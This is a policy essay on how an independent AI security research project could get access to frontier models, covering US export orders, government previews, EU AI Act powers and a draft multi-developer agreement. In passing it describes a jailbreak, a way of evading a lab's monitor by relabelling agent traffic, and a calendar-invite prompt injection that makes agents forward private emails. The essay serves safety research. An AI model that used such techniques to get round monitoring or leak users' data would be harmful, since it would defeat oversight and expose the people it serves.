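Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

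The government was worried about a jailbreak. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company says it reviewed a demonstration in which this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

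Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and the letter contained no details that outsiders could check. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government restricted a model for doing something defenders do every day. Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop essentially all new releases, because probably no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects to how the government was making such decisions, arguing that a small group was treating access to these models as a national security matter and deciding it with little public debate. It also argues that the focus on frontier models could distract from basic protections, such as better login systems and resistance to phishing. Allied countries had also learned that they could lose a model overnight, which gave them a reason to rely on open-weight models instead.

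On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could control who used it.

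The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic didn't meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

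A research team that started a 20-business-day test of Fable 5 on its release date would have lost 12 of those days. It would also have had to check whether the safeguards changed during the gap, because comparing results from before and after is valid only if the safeguards stayed the same.

The episode may have a more lasting effect on developers' willingness to let outsiders look for jailbreaks, because a narrow finding that reached officials without enough context helped take a product off the market worldwide. A shared project would need to agree with each developer on when to tell the government about a flaw and how to describe its severity. RUSI mentions that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for rating such flaws, which could help if officials use it before they act.

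### What "deemed exports" mean for an international team

US export law covers more than shipments abroad. If someone in the United States gives a foreign person controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. (Permanent residents and refugees normally don't count as foreign persons.)

Mayer Brown considers two parts of the June letter new. Earlier controls had applied at most to a model's weights or source code, but this time the Commerce Department restricted the model itself. It also treated the use of a model through an API as a release of that technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests many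 legislators thought it lacked this power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department's legal theory is open to challenge, but the court may have nothing left to decide because the controls were lifted. In that case, the department could try the same approach again.

Suppose a project has eight researchers, five of them American and the others from Canada, Germany and India. Under an order like the one in June, the three foreign researchers would lose access, because the license requirement applied to allies and adversaries alike. Moving to the project's American office wouldn't restore their access.

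Blocking their logins might not be enough, either. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies may also have to control indirect use through internal tools and autonomous agents. If the German researcher started an automated attack program that sent prompts to the model, this could count as an export even though the researcher never used the model directly. Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading of the letter could also cover foreign persons who receive a model's answers remotely, so the project would need legal advice before it let the German researcher read transcripts that American colleagues had collected.

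The project could prepare by giving everyone a separate account and recording which of its tools call which models. A developer that has learned since June to separate users by nationality might cut off only foreign users next time, and the project would then know which work could continue. These steps wouldn't have preserved its access in June, because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. The project could also ask for its foreign staff to be included in any exemption, as the trusted partners' employees were on June 26.

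Hiring only Americans would avoid most of this trouble, but the project would lose many of the people who can do the work and would be less credible as an international effort. Open-weight models are a better backup, because an order to Anthropic doesn't affect models the project has already downloaded.

### The government's preview

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the US government a chance to see certain models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

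A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorize a mandatory license for new models.

The order could still delay outside research. Suppose a developer has a model ready on March 1, gives the government the full 30 days, and then lets trusted partners use the model for two weeks before the public release. A project that counts as a trusted partner can start on March 31, and everyone else must wait until April 14. The order doesn't specify whether an outside evaluator counts as a trusted partner, or whether a developer may let one in during the government's 30 days.

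Organizations may also find it hard to know how to qualify for early access. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Research on models' own weaknesses might fit, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no established criteria. It recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. A shared project could then at least tell whether it is worth applying.

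The Federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests having federally funded research centers provide an outside check on the government's assessments. These centers already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal wouldn't give universities or independent nonprofits access to the models.

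The government finished the framework for the preview in August but didn't publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, a coalition asked the president to release it. The coalition accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that confidential priority access for the government raises questions of accountability (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

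A voluntary preview can also be hard to refuse. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and told the government who the partners were, though Sam Altman wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI was not under an export order, but it had just seen the government issue one against Anthropic.

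The rules may change again soon. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force has commissioned a report on three subjects, one of which is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

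### Why British testers had to wait

The UK's AISI has tested many American models before release. In April, for example, it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. It also tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release.

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. Anthropic had already declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

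A senior US official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more specific reason: the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

That reason makes some sense for an unreleased model that can find software flaws. It makes less sense once the model is public, because British testers can use it like any other customer. They still lose the time to test before release, and possibly access to versions with reduced safeguards. This loss matters most for problems that a developer can still fix easily before launch.

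The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. This latest reported change removes an obstacle but doesn't oblige any developer to give AISI access, so British testers may not have seen every major model since then.

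An independent project should expect a weaker position than AISI, which is part of an allied government and employs its own security team. If the US government can ask developers to keep models from AISI for a few weeks, it can do the same to a nonprofit with staff in several countries. The request was also informal, so AISI had no published order to appeal or challenge in court.

### What US testing agreements give outsiders

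AISI's main American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release.

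Independent researchers gain little directly from these testing agreements. The agreements give the government access, but a university researcher can't use them to request a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements also didn't provide for public transparency about the testing.

CAISI's testing has some indirect benefits. Users are safer if CAISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI also shows that a company can give outsiders several versions of its filters without losing control of the model. A shared project could ask for similar terms. It might also work for CAISI as a contractor, although the government would then probably decide what the project could publish.

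Even government testers have limited influence. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such testing is of limited use if testers can't verify the released product and the company doesn't have to listen to them. A shared project would have the same problem if its agreement covered only one early version, so it should ask for a short retest of the final one.

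The White House has also obtained a promise of outside audits. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the former xAI signed an accord that calls for independent assessment and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. (Trump called it "morally binding".)

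Each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

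The accord could help a shared project get access, because six companies need auditors at the same time. If several of them chose the project, it could negotiate one set of terms with them all. But each company chooses its own auditor, and with less than a month between the announcement and the deadline, it may well choose an organization it already knows. An auditor that checks internal controls also may not be allowed to attack the models.

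The usefulness of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends giving auditors secure access to non-public information and letting them examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally. It proposes four levels of assurance, with the lowest as the baseline for all frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord's requirements are much less specific, so two companies could comply while giving their auditors very different access.

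### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a legal right to examine models, which neither the executive order nor the accord does. Article 91 lets the European Commission require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model itself for two reasons:

- the information it has obtained isn't enough to show whether the provider is complying with the Act;
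- it wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

The AI Office can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It has to give its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since August 2, 2026, so companies and courts have had little time to test their limits.

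Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is the closest the Act comes to giving outsiders a right of access, but researchers can't invoke it themselves. The Commission decides which model to examine and whom to appoint, and the experts work on its questions under its confidentiality rules. A shared project could use such an appointment to investigate a specific suspicion, but couldn't plan a year of research around it.

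The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act offers researchers more. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators to test their riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

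After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- its raw reasoning, if available;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code also protects these evaluators. A signatory may not train its models on their tests without permission, and may not sue them or cut off their access because of their testing or publications. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. The signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks.

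This is a better offer than most vetted-access programs make, because it covers research on the model itself and protects researchers from both legal action and losing their accounts. A project comparing several signatories' models could rely on one set of rules instead of negotiating a safe harbor with each company.

But the code has gaps. RUSI points out that it asks for "appropriate access" without defining the term, which is why Charnock and colleagues could match it to three different levels of access. Each company also decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and publishes its own selection criteria. The free access after release doesn't cover models that stay inside the company.

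The purpose is also limited to systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Research on an agent that could be tricked into attacking infrastructure would probably qualify but, as with the Schiff–Banks bill, research on an assistant that leaks one person's email probably wouldn't.

Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The former xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that haven't signed still have to comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU, so the AI Office can use Article 92 against them too, but outside researchers can't hold them to the code's promises.

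### State laws and bills in Congress

State laws in the US have so far done more for transparency than for access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report, when they release a new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it involved none. The law protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but not outsiders who jailbreak a model. New York's RAISE Act similarly focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

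Illinois has considered going further, with a bill to verify whether companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer reported in April that AVERI, a research group that promotes AI auditing, had endorsed the bill. Verification would require access to non-public evidence, but an auditor checking compliance could still have little opportunity to do new security research.

Three bills in Congress would make testing compulsory throughout the country. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe them as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how strict the rules are:

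| Bill | Who would test the models | Rules for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Each advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would probably be more useful to a shared project, because the project could try to become one of the verification organizations. The SAFE bill would give government employees the deepest access. It would also cover models before a company uses them internally, which is important because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

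None of the three bills would prevent states from passing stronger laws, and none would help soon. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, the measures would start in July 2028, and developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

### Should access be compulsory?

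The best argument for compelling access is that it reaches developers that would rather stay out. Companies could leave METR's pilot silently, and a company with a serious weakness has the most reason to do so. A law can remove that option. It also helps because each developer might otherwise wait for the others to join. A large enough penalty for staying out would make joining the better choice, and no developer would fall behind its competitors by cooperating.

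Voluntary testing also leaves gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 may miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. A law could require developers to take part, but it could still define covered models too narrowly or allow too little time for review.

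Developers may tell a regulator less than they would tell a researcher. RUSI writes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% of sales would be $1.2 billion. If sharing an internal document raised the chance of such a fine by one percentage point, it would cost the company $12 million on average. A researcher can't impose a fine, so the company risks much less by sharing the same document with one.

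A regulator can still demand the document, but only if it knows what to ask for. For security research, the most useful evidence is often something nobody thought to request, such as an engineer's note about a strange test result. If answers may become evidence in a legal case, lawyers will check them first, and employees may write fewer such notes. Lawyers reviewed the answers to METR's questionnaire even though METR had no power to punish anyone, so compulsory access would probably make this worse.

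If a shared project had to pass everything on to a regulator, developers would treat it like a regulator, and it could lose its advantage. Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them, instead of to their regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A law on AI could similarly prevent regulators from using what a developer told researchers, with exceptions for crimes and urgent dangers. Reports from developers would be harder to make anonymous, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots.

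Letting a government hold the findings also creates risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers. A shared project's collection of working attacks could become a target too, and a government might also want to use those attacks itself. The NSA, which runs the classified tests under the executive order, both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones. Developers and foreign researchers might reasonably want to know whether it would report every flaw it learned about.

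A government that can compel access can usually also restrict it. All three bills in Congress include a power to block models, and the June order showed how quickly officials can use such a power after a single jailbreak report. A developer that expects this will be more careful about whom it lets test its models. The law can reduce this problem by setting out in advance what evidence justifies a block and how the developer can respond. Anthropic said that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

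Legal compulsion therefore seems to work better for some kinds of access than others. A legislature can fairly easily require developers to let qualified outsiders test released models, to disclose which filters are active, and not to punish the testers for publishing. Compliance is easy to check and reveals few trade secrets. Compelling a company to let researchers explore its training records is much harder, because a reluctant company can obey the letter of the law and still leave out whatever would make the records understandable.

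## What would a workable arrangement with all developers look like?

Laws can't easily make a reluctant company explain its training records, so a shared project would have to get its deepest access by agreement. Before drafting a contract, the project and the developers have to decide where the research will take place, because whoever runs the computers can usually see the tests and stop them.

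### Four places to do the research

| Host | Research depth | Security | Independence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer's interface | Good for queries and fine-tuning, limited for internals | Weights stay where they are | Weak, because the developer can watch tests and end access | Low for the project, moderate for each developer |
| Neutral secure facility | Potentially full access to several models side by side | One more place from which someone could steal weights | Strong, if the project controls the machines | High |
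| Government laboratory | Deep where the law compels it | Strong, but an attractive target | Strong toward developers, weak toward the government | Taxpayers pay |
| Staff in each company | Best view of training and internal practices | Strong, because material stays on company devices | Weak, because the company approves people and supplies equipment | High, mostly for staff |

Opening their own interfaces is the step developers could take soonest. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 access, which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, is clearly within reach for frontier companies today. Developers can also promise not to study the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention where needed", meaning the company doesn't keep a tester's prompts or the model's answers, though testers still have to trust OpenAI to do this.

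Independence depends on who controls the computers as well as who designs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, money and models it needs. Of the 12 African evaluation projects it studied, those that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. It found a similar division of work in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, where the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test, but there is no record of it running a model. A shared project that wrote attacks for developers to run would similarly control the design but not the computers.

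A neutral facility would prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends secure test environments of this kind and compares them to the sites that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions. By January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried secure enclaves for this purpose, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

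The facility would also be expensive. A model whose weights take up a terabyte needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means two standard eight-chip servers. Hosting one such model from each of five companies would take 80 chips and cost about $1.4 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, before staff and security. A single break-in could also expose all five companies' models.

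The project could start the facility with open-weight models, whose weights are already public. This would let it build a record of keeping the attacks it develops secure before it asked developers for closed weights.

A government laboratory might get the deepest access without developers' consent. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules under which the Commission's right to examine a model would cover its weights, the infrastructure hosting it and every kind of access the company gives its own employees. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have all the power over AI oversight. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. A government laboratory also makes it harder for a shared project to include developers from every country. The international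 network of institutes, now called NAAIMES, has ten members, and China isn't one of them (NAAIMES, 2026).

People working inside a company can find flaws that outsiders would probably never think to look for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one that METR found at Anthropic. The monitoring system covered only traffic labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic let it bypass the monitor. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

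But working in a company's offices doesn't guarantee good access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't query the model involved. They also had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The best arrangement probably combines several kinds of access. The project could run most tests through the developers' interfaces and place a few people inside companies to look for backdoors. Its own facility would hold open-weight models and the collection of attacks, and could later hold closed weights too if enclaves become good enough. Government laboratories would be most useful for tests that need classified information.

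### What the existing standards cover

The project wouldn't have to invent its terms from nothing. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations by outsiders, in 2025. People at METR, Transluce and AVERI helped write it, so it reflects what testers want. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need four things:

- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internals;
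- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- freedom to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results.

AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators get background such as system prompts, information about training, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

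AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, which is a bigger limitation for research. A developer could meet every condition for a test in March and refuse the project access in April. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access for an assessment. A researcher who wants to know why a defense works at one company and fails at another needs lasting access at both.

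*Frontier AI Auditing* covers the whole company. A test of one model can be accurate and still mislead people if the company also runs a riskier internal tool that nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
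| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, filters they can switch off, a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
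| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already reach AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year. They expected the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest.

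These levels fit research less well than audits. A typical AAL-1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That helps a customer, but a researcher would also want to know why the attacks failed and whether the same defense would work on another company's model. The levels measure confidence about one company, so they don't require the same tests at every company or permission to try attacks developed on one company's model against another's.

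They also combine types of access that a security project would want separately. Researchers need activations and gradients to search for backdoors, and AAL-2 may not fully provide these. AAL-3 does, but as part of years of oversight that extends to the company's decision-making, and much of that oversight wouldn't help them find a backdoor.

Building defenses could also create a conflict of interest. If the project designs a filter for a developer and later audits that developer, it will be judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testers both attack a system and help its owner fix it. Combining the two roles seems fine for research, but if the project also served as an official auditor, it would need a separate team for the audits.

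### Models, safeguards and credits

Ideally, every developer would sign the same agreement, and it would take effect once three had signed. The agreement would first have to define which models it covers, because otherwise a developer could offer only its best-behaved model. Developers keep many versions at once, including training checkpoints, previews for partners and models tuned for particular customers.

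Brundage and colleagues suggest counting a company among the most advanced if, within the past year, it has produced a system less than about three months behind the state of the art. The agreement could apply the same margin within each company and cover every model, released or not, that is at most three months behind the company's own best.

The deadline for giving the project a model should depend on when the developer starts using it, since the developer might never release it. The EU code's 20 business days is the best existing standard for how long a test should last, but it is meant for tests before a release. Suppose most of a developer's staff use a model for 16 weeks before its release. The project would have four weeks to test the model if it got access 20 business days before release, and 14 weeks if it got access two weeks after most of the staff did. Charnock and colleagues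 warn that a model can change a lot in the last 20 business days before release, so the agreement should include a short retest of the final version.

The clause on safeguards lets researchers tell whether a filter, a refusal or a lack of ability stopped an attack. OpenAI has given testers "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, but it provides models that are public or ready for release unless an evaluation requires more, and OpenAI presumably decides when one does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has a better rule for information, under which evaluators get any other information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The same rule could apply to safeguards.

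AEF-1's "enough computing power" is the right principle for credits and rate limits, but a contract needs to specify a number. The prompt injection study sketched earlier would need 120,000 runs per developer, with about 42 running at a time over 20 days. A guarantee of 50 simultaneous runs would cover it.

Free credits make the research affordable but leave it dependent on the companies that provide them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or credits, and never makes payment depend on the results. The agreement should include the same rule, but the rule wouldn't stop a company from declining to renew the credits after an unwelcome report. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but count credits as only partly the evaluator's own.

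Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. If companies paid a year in advance, one that left mid-year couldn't take back its money, but it could still withdraw access to its models. The fund would therefore protect the project's staff and its work on other models better than its access to that company's models.

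### Security, liability and staff

Security duties protect both the developer's secrets and the people whose systems a model might attack. The best existing text on containment is the set of practices Anthropic introduced for outside testers after the summer's incidents. Patent lawsuits offer a good model for handling confidential documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that experts in those cases read a company's source code on secured computers in a lawyer's office, that they take no copies away, and that every inspection is logged.

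All the developers should accept a single security review of the project, since five separate reviews would waste months. The EU might eventually provide a standard for such a review. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help work out how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

Existing arrangements offer much less to copy on liability. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published cover confidentiality and publication, but not who pays if a model under test breaks into a third party's computer. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors to depend on following best practices, and want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable.

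A fair rule might be that whoever is responsible for a safeguard pays when it fails. Hurel and colleagues already assign each control on their list to the developer, the tester or both, and the agreement could adopt that division. If both were responsible, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they could split the cost equally.

Suppose a model escapes because the project didn't check its network barrier, and causes $2 million in damage. A nonprofit project with a yearly budget of $3 million probably wouldn't survive the bill. The agreement could require the project to carry $1 million of insurance and have the developer pay the rest. Developers may dislike this, but they would have to pay the full $2 million if they made the same mistake running the test themselves.

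A clause on staff nationality would deal with orders like the one in June, which cut off foreign researchers, including those from allied countries. The exemption the Commerce Department later gave to trusted partners and their foreign employees is the best starting point for the clause's wording. The agreement could commit each developer to apply for a similar exemption or a license for named researchers, keep access open for everyone an order doesn't affect, and add any lost days to the end of the test.

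Developers will want to approve individual researchers. There is a precedent in international nuclear inspections, where a country has to consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. To prevent abuse of this power, a developer should have to give a reason for rejecting someone, and nationality should count as a reason only where the law requires it.

Developers may also want a cooling-off period before a researcher takes a job with a competitor. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. A similar rule would be reasonable here if it applied only to jobs and left researchers free to study another developer's models for the project.

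### Publication and exit

A notice period gives a developer time to fix a flaw without letting it hide the flaw forever. The best existing standard is the EU code, which normally limits the delay to 30 business days. If the flaw is still unfixed after that, the project could publish the finding without the working attack.

A shared project should also check for restrictions like those in OpenAI's published excerpts. These require written approval before any publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased "versions and snapshots", as confidential. Suppose the project finds a flaw in a March snapshot and OpenAI releases a later version in May. The finding could stay confidential because the March snapshot was never released, and researchers would have to find the flaw again in the May version. The excerpts also make the agreement's terms confidential. A shared project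 should refuse that condition, because readers can't judge its independence without knowing the terms.

Some flaws will be in models that only their developer uses, and publishing those flaws might reveal a lot and help few people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if that fails.

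The agreement also has to cover court demands for the project's findings. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach, and the project could face a similar order. The project should promise to tell the developer about any such demand, if the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

METR's current terms with Anthropic are the best available for redactions, because they limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance and let METR say whether it thinks each one was justified. The project should also follow Transluce's rule and publish what it requests and what the company declines. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes about access, which would also work for disputes about redactions.

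The exit clause has to let developers leave without suppressing bad results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions that developers could have a right to withdraw before evaluators publish. That right would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would recreate the main weakness of METR's pilot. A better clause would let a developer end future access with, say, 60 days' notice. The project would announce the departure and could still publish what it had already found.

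If a company stays in the arrangement but stops cooperating, financial auditing offers a useful precedent: when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors can count the refusal against it in their conclusions. The project could similarly report that it was unable to rule out a flaw, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of one.

### Five developers, three signatures

Suppose the project approaches five developers. A, B and C sign the agreement. D offers only its public interface, and its terms allow testing but not jailbreaks. E publishes its weights and otherwise ignores the project. This is what researchers can do with each:

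| Task | A, B and C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure prompt injection | Released and internal models, with filters on or off | The released product only, if D permits the attacks | The downloaded model, but not E's internal models |
| Test safeguards | Remove them one at a time | See only whether the product as a whole refuses | Test refusal training, but not the filters on E's own service |
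| Look for backdoors | Search activations and gradients, and some training records on site | Guess at triggers | Search everything in the model, but not the training data |
| Build a defense | Train it into the model and retest | Build filters or rules around the model | Change the model freely, though E need not adopt the result |

Now suppose D has allowed prompt injection tests, and the researchers find that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation can make an agent forward private emails. The attack works in 6% of runs on A's model, 5% on B's, 0.5% on C's, 4% on D's and 9% on E's.

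The researchers start with E's model because they can change it without asking anyone. They train it on examples in which the right response is to ignore instructions that arrive in a tool's output, and the attack's success rate falls from 9% to 1%. Then they use the same examples to fine-tune the other two vulnerable models they can train. The rate falls from 6% to 1% on A's model, but only from 5% to 4% on B's. B's engineers explain that their agents receive calendar entries in a format that looks like a user's message, so the researchers know what to try next.

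With D, the researchers can only report the attack and send the training examples. D's rate will fall to about 0.7% if its model responds like A's, or to 3.2% if it responds like B's. The researchers can't tell which is more likely because they don't know how D formats its data. If they test D's product again and find a lower rate, they still won't know whether D retrained the model or just added a filter for calendar invitations.

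With the three signatures, the project has most of what it needs to understand the flaw. It can also use what it learns from A and B to advise D and E, but it can't check what D did with the advice. Nor can it see whether D's or E's next model has the same problem until that model comes out.

With a company like D, the project could also start with tests that outsiders write and the developer runs on its own checkpoints, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests for early pilots. D could do this and reveal only the results. But D could train on the tests or report only the good results, so this works better as a first step toward cooperation than as a replacement for it.

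### Do results carry over from open-weight models?

If findings on E's model also held for D's, the project would hardly need D's help. The evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. Open-weight models helped researchers develop some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, but in the Gray Swan replay, attacks that had beaten an open-weight model failed against Claude Opus 4.5. Open-weight models seem useful for finding attacks on weakly defended closed models, but not very useful for the best-defended ones.

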